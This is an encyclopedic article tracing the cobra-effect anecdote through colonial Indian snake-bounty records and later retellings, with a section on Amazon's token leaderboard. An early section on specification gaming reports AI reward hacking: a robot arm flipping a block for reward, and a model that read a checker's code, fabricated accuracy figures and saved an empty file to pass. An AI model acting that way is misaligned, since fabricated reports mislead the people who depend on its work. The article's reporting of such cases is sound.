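# The cobra effect, the Soviet nail factory and other doubtful stories about perverse incentives

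## Perverse incentives and the stories told about them

A perverse incentive is a reward that encourages the harm its designers hoped to reduce, or produces some other result they did not want. Economists look for perverse incentives in taxes, subsidies, bounties and pay schemes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to explain why a machine can do what its objective literally requires and still be useless to the people who built it. Both groups illustrate the idea with a few historical anecdotes, especially those about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, a Soviet nail factory and a bounty on rats in Hanoi under French rule. An anecdote can illustrate an idea well whether or not the events took place.

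### From a goal to a number

Most of these schemes begin with a goal that nobody can count directly, such as a healthy city or a well-educated child. Someone in charge therefore picks a proxy measure, which is a countable thing that stands in for the goal. Rat tails at a collection point stand in for rats killed, and test scores stand in for education. Next comes a reward for raising the number, which may be money, promotion or a better place on a list. People who want the reward change their behaviour, and there is nearly always more than one way to raise the number, including easier ways that don't serve the goal.

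Schools are the usual example. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that once test scores become a target, teachers may start teaching to the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of the quality of the education. Economists call this tendency Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Choosing a better number is hard, partly because indicators always miss something. A University of Bonn interview (2023) with Oliver Braganza, one of the four researchers behind that paper, describes them as attempts to capture a complex underlying reality. Sometimes the information needed doesn't exist yet. Journal editors would like to know whether other laboratories can repeat a result before they accept a paper, but, as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*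 notes, nobody knows this when they must decide. There are practical limits too, since a test has room for only so many questions. People also sometimes choose a number because it is readily available. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score for a scientist's career that the physicist J.E. Hirsch built from citation counts, largely because a database already held them.

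So the proxy and the goal differ even before anyone tries to cheat, and competition gives people a reason to widen the gap. *Proxyeconomics* makes the strong claim that any proxy measure in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors, which would mean that no such system is safe from Goodhart's law.

An incentive is perverse when the easiest way to raise the measured number does damage. Suppose a city funds its fire stations according to the number of calls they answer, intending to reward the busiest crews. A station that spends its time on fire prevention will get fewer calls and therefore less money, so crews have a financial reason to neglect the work that would most reduce fires.

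The same rule can go wrong in a milder way. A station might log false alarms, which wastes the city's money without causing more buildings to burn. Both this and neglecting prevention are perverse incentives under the definition above, but only neglecting prevention makes the original problem worse, because more buildings burn. The German economist Horst Siebert had this worse kind of failure in mind when he coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001. People retelling such stories often turn the milder failure into the worse one without any new evidence.

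### The terms for AI systems

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective but misses what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on top of another. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework, without learning the material.

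Reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which a system in training or under test gets a high reward or score without doing the intended task. The flipped Lego block qualifies, because the arm was collecting reward in training. If a machine in everyday use follows a user's instruction literally and misses the point, that is specification gaming but not reward hacking, because no score is at stake.

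*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a more recent case, from a test of language models that can run programs and edit files. The task was to prepare some data, train a small predictive model on it and report the model's accuracy. An automatic checker confirmed that the report contained three accuracy figures and that a file for the trained model existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read the checker's code and found that the checker never opened the model file. It then invented three plausible figures and saved an empty file. The submission passed every automatic check, and Thaman caught the fabrication only by recomputing the results on hidden data.

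Here the proxy measure is the checker's verdict and the goal is a working model. The steps are the same as in a school or a fire station, but a machine and a person may go wrong for different reasons.

### Three stories as people usually tell them

In the cobra story, the British authorities in Delhi, worried about the number of venomous snakes, offer a bounty for every dead cobra. The scheme seems to work until residents start breeding cobras for the income. The authorities find out and stop paying, the breeders release their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ends up with more cobras than before the bounty.

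In the story of the Soviet nail factory, planners set a target by weight, and the factory meets it by making one gigantic, useless nail. In a longer version, the planners first set a target for the number of nails, the factory makes huge numbers of tiny ones, and the planners switch to weight to fix the problem.

In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a cent for each dead rat and accepted the tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. The catchers had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed and supply more.

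People tell these stories to make the same point, but some claim more than others. In the cobra story, the bounty increases the number of cobras. In the nail story, the country only fails to get usable nails. The rat story, in this short form, describes a fraud and suggests that the rat population grew, but gives no figure. Confirming every detail about the tailless rats would not show whether Hanoi had more rats at the end.

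### Five questions

It is therefore better to take each story apart than to ask whether it is "true". Five questions do most of the work:

1. What is the earliest source?
2. Did the scheme exist?
3. Did people game it?
4. Did the problem get worse?
5. Was the gaming the cause?

The date of the earliest source matters because a story first recorded a century after the events has had a century to be embellished. The writer's evidence matters too. An official who inspected a breeding shed is a more reliable source than a newspaper correspondent repeating what people were saying, and a cartoon is not evidence that the events happened.

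It is usually easiest to establish whether a scheme existed, since governments that pay bounties leave regulations and accounts behind. A real bounty makes the stories told about it seem more credible, but proof that officials paid for dead snakes is not evidence that anyone bred snakes to collect the money.

The strongest evidence of gaming is a case that someone observed, investigated or prosecuted, or an admission by someone who did it. A contemporary allegation, meaning a claim made at the time without a known case behind it, is much weaker. Such a claim may be right, since people who run bounties have good reason to suspect fraud, but their suspicion may also lead them to report fraud before they have found any.

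We can tell whether the problem got worse only if someone measured it before and after by some means other than the proxy. A count of rat tails, for example, doesn't show how many rats are alive. Few administrations made a separate count, and many good stories therefore lack this evidence.

Even if a pest population measurably rose under a bounty, people gaming the bounty may not have caused the rise. Rats may multiply because of a mild winter or a new sewer. A bounty may also backfire without any cheating, if honest hunters hunt in a way that helps the animals. Attributing the rise to gaming requires some idea of how much gaming there was and what would have happened without it.

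### Amazon's token leaderboard

In the spring of 2026, Amazon employees were reportedly giving AI programs needless work to climb an internal ranking. The ranking counted tokens, the small units of text and other data that an AI model processes. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for running up the count.

The original news report, published at the time of the events, is the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* of 12 May 2026. The reporting is careful, but the evidence for its central claim is thin. Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to generate unnecessary activity. One of them said the tracking "creates perverse incentives".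 None of the people quoted admitted to doing this themselves. In its printed reply, Amazon praised the tool but did not address the unnecessary activity.

The story changed slightly as soon as it was retold. Fortune (2026), summarising it on the day it appeared, said employees were tokenmaxxing "at their boss' request". The Financial Times had described pressure to use AI, but had also reported that Amazon told staff the figures would play no part in performance evaluations and discouraged managers from judging people by them. By June, another Fortune (2026) article had turned the "unnecessary" activity into "hollow, meaningless tasks". These changes simplified the story within a month, while everyone involved was still available for comment, though none of them amounts to invention.

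The scheme existed, although its origin is disputed. Amazon closed a leaderboard called KiroRank on 29 May and told Fortune that it had been a trial version that only some employees used. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), a company spokesperson adds that employees had built it and that it was never a formal or approved tool. Amazon also said that it does not require teams to use AI, which seems at odds with the 80 per cent target. Employees gained only a rank, some internal badges and, if they believed that managers were watching, a slight sense of safety.

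Stronger evidence of the gaming emerged after the first report. Several employees told the technology news site 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranks, one of them after management had complained that they were not using AI enough. These employees are anonymous, but they were describing their own conduct, so the claim is more than a contemporary allegation. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which summarises a later Financial Times report, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but had cost the company money because employees inflated their token use. The official closing announcement gave a more flattering reason, that the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. How many employees inflated their figures remains unknown.

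Whether the problem got worse depends on what the problem was. If Amazon wanted its engineers to get more useful work out of AI, showing that it got worse would require evidence that they got less. Neither the original report nor a follow-up from late October, Osmonbekov (2026), *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, measures this. The limited evidence available points the other way. Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's software engineers, calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that they could drive up costs if used as targets. But it also reports that these metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo is a company's account of its own policy, and it concerns AI use in general rather than the people at the top of KiroRank. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea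 that the push for AI use left Amazon's engineering worse off.

The leaderboard counts as a perverse incentive because it led to wasted computing, a real and unwanted cost, but nobody has shown that it was a cobra effect. Even the cost is hard to trace to the gaming alone, because honest use of AI was spreading through the company in the same months and also consumed tokens. In explaining why Amazon counted tokens, Terkowitz concedes that the outcomes the company cares about arrive late and are "hard to isolate from other trends".

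## Snake bounties in British India and the rumour of cobra breeding

British officials in India paid for dead snakes in many provinces over several decades. They repeatedly heard that people were breeding snakes to collect the money, but nobody has yet produced an eyewitness account of a breeding operation from the period.

The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue and conservation group, compiled the fullest collection of evidence, *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, from old newspapers, a naturalists' journal and government files. The group regards the breeding story as a colonial slur and wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", but its documents are valuable whether or not one agrees. Several other sources from the period fill gaps in the collection, and some cast doubt on the group's conclusion.

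In *Destruction of life by wild animals and venomous snakes in India* (1878), the physician Sir Joseph Fayrer put deaths from snakebite at more than 20,000 a year and thought the true figure was probably higher. Doctors had no cure, so killing the snakes seemed the obvious alternative to officials. One doctor, John Shortt, offered 500 rupees for an effective remedy, and the Maharajah of Travancore added another 1,000, but according to the Friends of Snakes Society nobody ever won the prize.

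The bounties were small. A rupee contained 16 annas and an anna contained 12 pies. Two annas, a common bounty for a snake, were worth about threepence in British money.

### Madras, 1872 to 1873

By 1872, the Bombay government had been paying snake bounties for more than fifteen years. In Bankura, a small district of Bengal, officials paid for 44,450 supposedly venomous snakes between 29 May and 7 December 1869, mostly at four annas each. The figure comes from *Indian Snakes* (1874), a handbook by Nicholson, an army surgeon who had recently run a bounty himself.

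In 1872 the government of the Madras Presidency, which covered much of southern India, began to pay two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake. That March people brought in 74 snakes and earned 18 shillings and sixpence. In March 1873 they brought in 425,057 and earned £5,313. Over the full year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society takes these numbers from a British newspaper, the Morning Advertiser of 23 September 1873. They look like real accounts, because the payments match the rate per snake.

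People brought in about a third of the year's snakes in that one month. Breeding is not needed to explain growth that might look suspiciously fast. The bounty covered every venomous species, and word of it was still spreading. The newspaper's correspondent thought the total would have been three times as high if every part of the Presidency had been equally keen.

On 28 May 1873 the government halved the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. The same article, which drew on the Medical Times and Gazette, contains the earliest version of the breeding claim that the society found. "It was alleged", the correspondent wrote, that some local people "used to breed cobras on purpose to get the rewards". The correspondent named no source or place and gave no grounds for the allegation. The correspondent also had doubts about it, because so much of the Presidency was wild scrub that there seemed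 to be no limit to the number of snakes people could catch.

The correspondent guessed that the government cut the reward because officials had come to think snake-killing "might be too dear". The Friends of Snakes Society goes further and concludes that the concern was "clearly" financial and had nothing to do with fraud. The society infers this without quoting any reasons from the order itself, but the inference is reasonable, because a government worried about cobra farms would hardly have gone on paying for cobras while it dropped every other species. But a lower price also makes cheating less attractive, and officials may have had both cost and fraud in mind.

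### A surgeon buys cobras in Bangalore

In the same month that Madras cut its reward, Nicholson began testing a bounty in Bangalore for the government of Mysore. He paid eight annas for each cobra, four times the original Madras rate. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), which draws on his official report, one group of villages took up snake hunting enthusiastically and sent in bags of as many as 20 cobras. Between 1 May and 30 September people handed in 1,400 venomous snakes, 1,225 of them to Nicholson himself. In August they brought an average of 32 a day, and the expense led him to cut the reward to three annas. Far fewer snakes came in after that.

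Nicholson came to think the whole policy absurd. He estimated that Bangalore had about 1,000 cobras to the square mile and expected the town to yield 2,000 a year for years to come. In his report he argued that a low reward would make no visible difference to their number, while a high one would send people to look for cobras in distant places, and these would be "kept alive until required for the market". Bangalore would then pay without limit and still have nearly as many cobras as before.

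This was a prediction about bringing in snakes from elsewhere, which is a different fraud from breeding them. Nicholson did record one small case of people keeping snakes for the reward. Two men who regularly sold him snakes got drunk one Sunday, and a cobra bit them both while they were playing with the animals they meant to hand in the next day. Both men survived. These documents contain no other first-hand account of anyone holding live snakes for a bounty, and these two meant to keep theirs only until Monday.

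His failure to mention breeding is some evidence that it wasn't happening. He examined and recorded the snakes himself, paid a high price for them, and wanted arguments against bounties. His book has a chapter attacking bounties that complains about their cost and warns that rewards would turn labourers into "snake-hunting loafers". A cobra farm would have been his best argument. Still, he watched one town for only five months, which may have been too short a time for anyone to set up a farm.

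Nicholson did find a much simpler weakness, which was that bounties were being paid for harmless snakes. Bangalore's municipality had run its own bounty in 1871 to reduce the number of venomous snakes, but he estimated that only about 5 per cent of those it paid for were venomous. Elsewhere, he wrote, the authorities relied on an office messenger to identify the snakes. He did not accuse the sellers of cheating, and many of them may not have known the difference. He had seen an Englishman with a reputation as an expert mistake a harmless snake for a cobra and even point out its poison fangs. Bangalore's payments for harmless snakes are still the best-documented gap between the proxy measure and the goal in any of the Indian schemes.

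### Bengal, 1874 to 1876

A trial in Bengal failed for the opposite reason, because hardly anyone took part. On 3 December 1874 the Friend of India and Statesman called it an "almost complete failure", in an article summarised by the Friends of Snakes Society. The authorities ran the trial in the wrong half of the year, the six months from November, and offered two annas a cobra. That was about what a day's regular work paid, and hunting cobras was dangerous and uncertain. In Howrah people also had to bring the snakes in alive, a journey of several hours. Most divisions reported no cobras, and a few districts reported 3, 11 or 21. The article does not suggest that anyone bred cobras for the bounty.

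Two years later the Driffield Times, a Yorkshire newspaper, printed a much more colourful account. It reported that people had killed 82,391 cobras in Bengal in 1875. The writer added that it was "even insinuated" that "the wily Hindoo" had taken up snake breeding on a large scale, and that nine-tenths of the dead cobras came from his back yard. The writer names no source and repeats the gossip with an ethnic sneer.

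The society treats the nine-tenths figure as absurd because it would mean people had reared more than 74,000 cobras in a province where the trial had brought in only a few dozen. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as the society notes, the trial ran outside the snake season and a scheme that ran through the rains would collect many more. The district of Bankura collected more than 44,000 snakes in about six months of 1869, when the season was right and the bounty was mostly twice as high. Large totals in Bengal are therefore believable without breeding, so they are poor evidence that cobras were bred.

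### Bombay officials consult the naturalists

In 1877 the provincial government of Bombay considered paying more for dead snakes but decided against it because officials expected people to breed them. Its resolution of 23 April discussed the previous year's returns, which showed 140,828 snakes destroyed in the coastal district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 in neighbouring Satara. Snakes were still killing far more people than other wild animals were, but officials wrote that there could be "little doubt" that higher rewards would simply "put a premium on breeding them".

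The Friends of Snakes Society found this resolution in the National Archives of India and correctly reads it as a prediction. The officials did not claim that anyone was breeding snakes at the existing rates, and they cited no case. Still, they were confident enough to base policy on the idea, four years after a journalist had passed it on with a reason to doubt it.

Ten years later the same government wrote to the Bombay Natural History Society for advice about the rewards in Satara and Ratnagiri. Among other things, it asked whether there was likely to be any truth in rumours that people there "frequently" bred snakes in confinement. H. M. Phipson, the society's honorary secretary, replied on 8 June 1887, and the society's journal printed part of his letter as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (Phipson, 1887). He had no hesitation in calling such breeding "highly improbable".

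Phipson's reasons were biological. Only four venomous snakes mattered in those districts. As far as he knew, the cobra had never bred in confinement. Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed either without a very carefully built snake house. The fourth, the krait, was not common there. He added that a Mr. Vidal thoroughly agreed with him. This was presumably G. W. Vidal, the civil servant who had contributed the general description of the district to the official gazetteer, Campbell's *Ratnagiri and Savantvadi* (1880), so he would have known the area well.

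He also offered an explanation for the rumours. People who worked in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs and naturally kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward if the young were venomous. He thought it "quite possible" that people had also sometimes caught a pregnant saw-scaled viper, kept her for a short time until she gave birth, and claimed for the young. Phipson saw little or no harm in keeping pregnant vipers, and thought the government should encourage the hatching of eggs.

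Phipson's letter is the most informed statement on the subject from the period, but it records only an expert's opinion. He does not report that he or Vidal visited a village, questioned a claimant or inspected a collection point. Whoever wrote the end of the printed note evidently thought the question was still open, remarking after the extract from Phipson's letter that district officers often mentioned rumours of such practices, and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better".

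### Fayrer says it would never pay

Fayrer returned to the subject in a note for the India Office dated 24 November 1891. Some people argued against rewards because they might lead people to breed snakes. He called the objection "futile", because "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes" when they took so long to reach full size. The Home Department in Calcutta sent copies of the note to governments across British India the following January. Like Phipson, Fayrer gave an opinion and did not report any investigation.

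Fayrer had to defend it in person a few months later, when he read a paper in London on 7 March 1892. *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* recommended a reward for every venomous snake and for no other kind. The Victoria Institute published it with the discussion that followed. W. B. Beatson, a retired surgeon-general who had spent thirty years in India, thought that trying to destroy the snakes was hopeless, partly because rewards led people to keep and breed them. "That would not pay," Fayrer said. "I have heard that it has been done," Beatson replied. He gave no place, date or name, but recalled reading about a district official who had paid for so many dead snakes that he did not know what to do with them.

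Beatson said himself that he was repeating talk, but his remark shows that experienced officers still took the rumour seriously twenty years after the Madras bounty. In his closing answer, Fayrer repeated that breeding would be far too costly and said the real waste was paying for harmless snakes. Nicholson had opposed rewards and Fayrer wanted more of them, but they agreed on this point.

### Two claims from the next century

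The strongest statement on the other side comes from William Eleroy Curtis, an American newspaper correspondent who wrote a series of letters about India for the Chicago Record-Herald in the winter of 1903–04. The letters later appeared as a book, *Modern India*. In the chapter *About Snakes and Tigers*, Curtis writes that the government paid out less than usual in rewards in 1901–02. He attributes this to the "discovery" that certain people "had gone into the business of breeding snakes for the reward", and adds that claimants would from then on have to show that their snakes had been wild.

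Curtis presents this as a fact that the authorities had established. He had obtained official returns from Calcutta on the instructions of the viceroy, Lord Curzon, so an official may well have told him the story. But he names no place or culprit and cites no order or trial. His figures are careless too. He gives the bounty as a dollar for every snake skin, but at that price the 69,668 snakes in his returns would have cost more than twice the $33,270 he reports for all animals. The fall he wants to explain was also small, since the yearly average was about $36,000. If the government did start to demand proof that snakes were wild, it must have issued orders, and those would be better evidence of breeding than any now known.

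In April 1907 a member of Parliament named Rees asked whether the Government of India still offered rewards for snakes, since, he said, the rewards encouraged professional snake charmers to breed them. Hansard (1907), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the written answer of John Morley, the Secretary of State for India. Morley said that local governments could offer rewards if they wished and that the total for all India did not usually exceed £200 a year, so he saw no need to interfere. He neither accepted nor denied Rees's claim about snake charmers. Rees gave no evidence for it, and £200 a year would not have supported cobra farming on any significant scale.

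### What a clutch of eggs was worth

Fayrer's argument from cost depends on how long a snake takes to grow up, which matters only if officials refused to pay for young snakes. Phipson's letter implies that officials in Bombay did pay for them, since people there were hatching eggs for the reward. Fayrer says that a cobra's clutch has 20 to 30 eggs, which hatch by natural heat in a warm place. At two annas a hatchling, a clutch was worth 40 to 60 annas. If a day's work paid about two annas, as the Friend of India and Statesman reported from Bengal, a person who found a clutch and hatched every egg earned as much as a labourer in 20 to 30 days.

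The answer varies a good deal with the reward:

| Place and time | Reward per snake | Value of 20 to 30 hatchlings | Days' pay at two annas a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, start of the 1873 trial | 8 annas | 160 to 240 annas | 80 to 120 |
| Bangalore, after the cut | 3 annas | 60 to 90 annas | 30 to 45 |
| Madras, 1872 to May 1873 | 2 annas | 40 to 60 annas | 20 to 30 |
| Madras, after May 1873 | 1 anna | 20 to 30 annas | 10 to 15 |
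| Bombay, average for 1889 | about 0.3 anna | 6 to 9 annas | 3 to 4 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every egg hatched and that officials paid the full rate for a newly hatched snake, which is documented only for Bombay, and only by implication. They also apply one wage from Bengal to the whole of India. The Bombay rate is an average, the 7,848 rupees that the province spent in 1889 divided by the 433,795 snakes it reported destroyed. The bounty for a cobra may have been higher. But even if half the eggs failed, a finder at the two-anna rate would still have earned 10 to 15 days' pay for very little work.

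Keeping adult cobras was harder, though cost was not the main obstacle. A catcher who kept a female alive gave up two annas immediately in the hope of earning 40 to 60 from her hatchlings. Fayrer told his London audience that captive cobras can live for weeks or even months without food or water, so keeping her need not have cost much. At these prices, his claim that breeding could never pay is wrong wherever officials accepted hatchlings.

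Phipson objected, more convincingly, that nobody knew how to breed cobras in captivity. A catcher could avoid the problem by finding a female already carrying eggs, much as Phipson thought people might have done with vipers. Running a farm that bred captive cobras over successive generations would have been far more difficult, and there was little reason to try in a country where villagers could fill a bag with 20 wild cobras.

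Hatching eggs for the reward still took snakes out of the wild, because the young died at a government office instead of growing up. This is presumably why Phipson approved. The government got less for its money, since many of the hatchlings would have died young anyway and killing an adult cobra does more for public safety than killing a hatchling. The practice was therefore at worst a mildly perverse incentive that wasted money without adding to the number of snakes. The population would have grown only if people had raised extra snakes and then released them, and no document from the period describes anyone releasing snakes because a bounty had ended.

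### Did the problem get worse?

Nobody counted the wild snakes, so the nearest thing to an independent measure is the number of deaths from snakebite. At first sight, the Madras figures look bad for the bounty. According to the British Library, recorded deaths doubled from 1,033 in 1871–72 to 2,094 in 1872–73, when the bounty was at its height and the government was paying for more than a million dead snakes.

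Better reporting is a more likely cause of the rise than snake breeding. Deaths from other wild animals rose even faster over the same two years, from 227 to 519, and snake breeding could not have caused that. Nicholson also reports 2,192 snakebite deaths in the Presidency in 1869, before the two-anna bounty began. The count for 1871–72 was unusually low, probably because officials missed about half the deaths.

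The later figures also show no surge in deaths as the payments dwindled and then stopped. According to the returns that Fayrer printed, Madras paid for only 340 snakes in 1889 and none in 1890, and recorded deaths in those years were 1,587 and 1,424. This is the reverse of what the cobra story would lead us to expect, but too much else changed in southern India over two decades for it to prove that ending a bounty is harmless.

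Fayrer's returns allow another rough test. If rewards were encouraging breeding, the provinces that paid the most per snake should have received unusually large numbers. In 1889 the Central Provinces spent about six annas for each snake destroyed and reported 1,395, while Bombay spent about a third of an anna and reported 433,795. Some provinces had more snakes than others, and Phipson mentions how common the saw-scaled viper was in Ratnagiri. The comparison cannot exclude a few breeders, but it makes breeding a very unlikely source of the biggest totals.

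The record best supports a more mundane kind of failure, in which the bounties did not reduce deaths. The Spectator observed on 17 August 1889 that the rewards the government offered and paid "do not diminish the volume of death". Nicholson had expected this because he thought there were far too many snakes for any affordable bounty to make a difference.

### How good is the case against the breeding story?

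The Friends of Snakes Society is right on its central point. It found no contemporary record of cobra breeding or of anyone being prosecuted for it, and there is none in Nicholson's book, the naturalists' journal or Fayrer's London discussion. Journalists have expressed similar doubts, including Le Breton (2024), who wrote in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* that little evidence supports the Delhi story. The society's contribution was to find the documents and quote them at length so that others can check them.

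Its conclusion that the events "almost certainly never happened" goes further than its evidence. The lack of any record is good evidence against a large breeding business followed by a mass release, because officials who wrote resolutions about the mere possibility would surely have written about the real thing. It is much weaker evidence against a villager having kept a pregnant cobra in a pot for a month, since a district officer who caught the villager might have refused to pay and written nothing down. Apart from Siebert's book, the society's references are all to English-language publications and government papers, and the latest newspaper it cites is from 1894. It does not discuss Curtis or Rees, or mention Beatson.

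The society also makes its experts sound more conclusive than they were. It presents Phipson's letter as an "expert investigation" and leaves out the closing remark that somebody still needed to find out the truth. It argues that Fayrer is an especially good witness because he favoured killing snakes and had every reason to defend the reward system. But that gave him a motive to dismiss the breeding objection to the rewards he was asking for. Nicholson would have been a better witness, because he disliked bounties and yet reported no breeding, but the society mentions him only for his estimate of the number of cobras.

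The argument about other animals is also weak. The Friends of Snakes Society finds it striking that the record contains no similar allegation about tigers or wolves, and suggests that the rumour came from the colonial imagination. The Driffield Times clearly shows prejudice, but snakes are small and lay eggs that anyone can pick up, whereas few people would raise a tiger for the bounty. In an earlier version of its report, the society wrote that "no one ever alleged" such a thing of tigers or wolves. Its current, narrower claim about the record is a fair correction.

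According to the society's report, Fayrer's paper of 1878 also documents cases in earlier wildlife bounty schemes in which officials falsified records or paid inflated claims. If so, government employees committed the fraud for which there is the best evidence.

### Delhi

None of these documents describes a bounty or a breeding scheme in Delhi. The city then belonged to the province of Punjab, whose government did pay for snakes. Fayrer's table of 1878 gives the rate as two annas a snake, and the later returns fit it closely. Fayrer reports that Punjab spent a little over 8,200 rupees on 68,501 snakes in 1889 and 4,313 rupees on 29,941 in 1890. Someone who killed a cobra in Delhi could therefore probably have claimed a reward, although the returns do not list the city separately.

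The number of snakes Punjab paid for fell by more than half between those two years, and recorded deaths from snakebite fell from 915 to 834. The allegations of breeding that can be tied to a place concern Madras, Bengal and the two Bombay districts. Beatson, Curtis and Rees did not name a place. The earliest allegation, in the Morning Advertiser, is about the Madras Presidency, whose capital is more than a thousand miles south of Delhi.

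## How the rumour became a story about Delhi

The nineteenth-century documents contain a rumour that people bred snakes for money. The modern story sets this in Delhi and includes officials who realise their mistake and breeders who release their snakes. Storytellers added these details at some point before 2012, but the record between the rumour and the modern story has a gap of more than eighty years.

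### Mark Twain's flies

In October 1906 the American writer Mark Twain dictated part of his autobiography about a bounty in his own house. Flies were a nuisance in Hartford, Connecticut, so his wife, Olivia Clemens, offered to pay George, the family's butler, for every fly he killed. Their children went into business with George and were soon delivering dead flies by the plateful. Within a few days there were no live flies left in the house, but the deliveries continued because the children had hired the rest of the neighbourhood to catch flies for a small commission.

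Twain added that any government could have warned her that paying for scalps gives a country more pests, whether American wolves, Australian rabbits or "snakes in India", because "every patriot goes to raising them". The *North American Review* printed this on 3 May 1907, a few weeks after Rees asked his question about snake charmers in Parliament. Twain had dictated it six months earlier, so neither man got the idea from the other's published words.

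British officials argued about whether people bred snakes for the reward, or would if it went up, but they did not claim that India had ended up with more snakes. Twain did, and his text seems to be the first to do so. But he was joking. He wrote about people handing in snake scalps, which don't exist, and didn't explain how snakes raised for slaughter would add to the number in the wild.

Twain's own anecdote doesn't fit the moral either, because nobody in Hartford bred flies. The children brought them in from outside, which is the fraud Nicholson had predicted in Bangalore. Olivia Clemens got the fly-free house she wanted, but she paid too much in bounties. As of October 2021, Wikipedia's *Perverse incentive* nevertheless introduces the passage as "a similar experience" to the cobra bounty.

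Twain was candid about his reliability. In the previous instalment he recalled that his mother took thirty per cent off whatever he told her. He also described a clergyman who stopped telling one of his own favourite anecdotes after finding that it was one part fact and twenty-four parts embroidery.

### A comic novel, a church manual and an economist

The Friends of Snakes Society writes that people repeated the allegation of 1873 for the next 150 years as though it were proven. It cites no sources from between the 1890s and 2001, so it has not shown this. The rumour may have survived in conversation or through readers of Twain. Someone may also have invented the story independently, since anyone could guess how a bounty on pests might go wrong without knowing about India.

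Terry Pratchett used much the same plot in his 1994 comic fantasy novel *Soul Music*. In a passage that a reader quoted on a forum discussing Boing Boing's *The Cobra Effect*, the city of Ankh-Morpork offers twenty pence for every rat tail. The number of rats falls for a week or two. Then people queue up with tails, the treasury empties, and there still seem to be plenty of rats. The city's ruler solves the problem by saying, "Tax the rat farms." Unlike in the cobra story, nobody releases the animals.

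The breeders' release of their cobras may have reached print two years later, in a guide to making churches grow. Wikipedia's sentence about the release cited page 126 of Christian A. Schwarz's *NCD Implementation Guide* (1996). The citation is second-hand, taken from page 326 of Leslie Brickman's *Preparing the 21st Century Church* (2002), so the 1996 date holds only if Brickman reported Schwarz accurately and added nothing. That date would make the ending at least five years older than the term "cobra effect". Either way, a church manual is weak evidence for events in colonial India.

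The story got its name from Siebert's *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book on how to avoid wrong turns in economic policy. Siebert was then a member of the German Council of Economic Experts, so the anecdote now had a respected economist behind it. The Friends of Snakes Society accuses him of repeating it without checking historical records. The society doesn't quote the passage or discuss his notes, so readers have to take this on trust. If Siebert did give a source, neither the society nor Wikipedia mentions it.

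They also leave it unclear whether Siebert set his version in Delhi or ended it with the snakes' release. Wikipedia credited him with the term but cited the church manual for the release, so his version may have ended earlier. This is only weak evidence, because Wikipedia's editors may have cited whichever book they had to hand.

### Delhi on the radio

By the summer of 2011 the story was circulating online with its unhappy ending. On 8 July the user shawndumas posted a link to a page about it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *Cobra effect* (2011). One reader there summarised the story as a bounty, then farming, then an end to the bounty and "more cobras than before". The same reader observed that the government wanted fewer cobras but had asked for "cobra corpses", which were a proxy measure.

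The story reached a much larger audience on 11 October 2012 through *The Cobra Effect*, an episode of Freakonomics, the popular economics podcast presented by Stephen Dubner. Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, told the story. In his version, "the British governor, or whoever, the person in charge in Delhi" thinks the city has too many cobras and offers a bounty. Some residents start farming them. The administration receives too many skins, decides the scheme was not so clever and cancels it.

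Mehrotra then asks what a farmer does with cobras he can't sell. "You just release them," he says. He is inferring what a cobra farmer would do, and doesn't mention anyone who saw it happen. His reasoning is not compelling, since people who killed cobras for a living could have killed the remaining ones, and would have had good reason not to release venomous snakes near their homes. He adds that the release made the menace worse "by a few orders of magnitude". Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold increase, but nobody had counted the city's cobras.

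In the Freakonomics transcript, nobody asks Mehrotra where he got the story. Dubner says the term "cobra effect" "goes back a while", though it was only eleven years old. Towards the end he concedes that the evidence about a bounty on wild pigs at Fort Benning, an American army base, is "a bit murky", even though a researcher had tracked the pigs. He gives no such warning about Delhi, where nobody had tracked the cobras.

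The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012) quoted Mehrotra's account four days later. The blurb for *The Cobra Effect*, an hour-long edition of the Freakonomics programme, lists Delhi, Hanoi and Fort Benning as places where "pest populations grew". The Delhi story, a finance professor's unsourced anecdote, appears there as a finding equal to the other two.

Wikipedia's editors then used the podcast as a reference for the cobra story. Their other references in October 2021 were Siebert, an article in *Psychology Today* and the two church books, the oldest of which dated from 1996. The references included several accounts of the story but no record from India.

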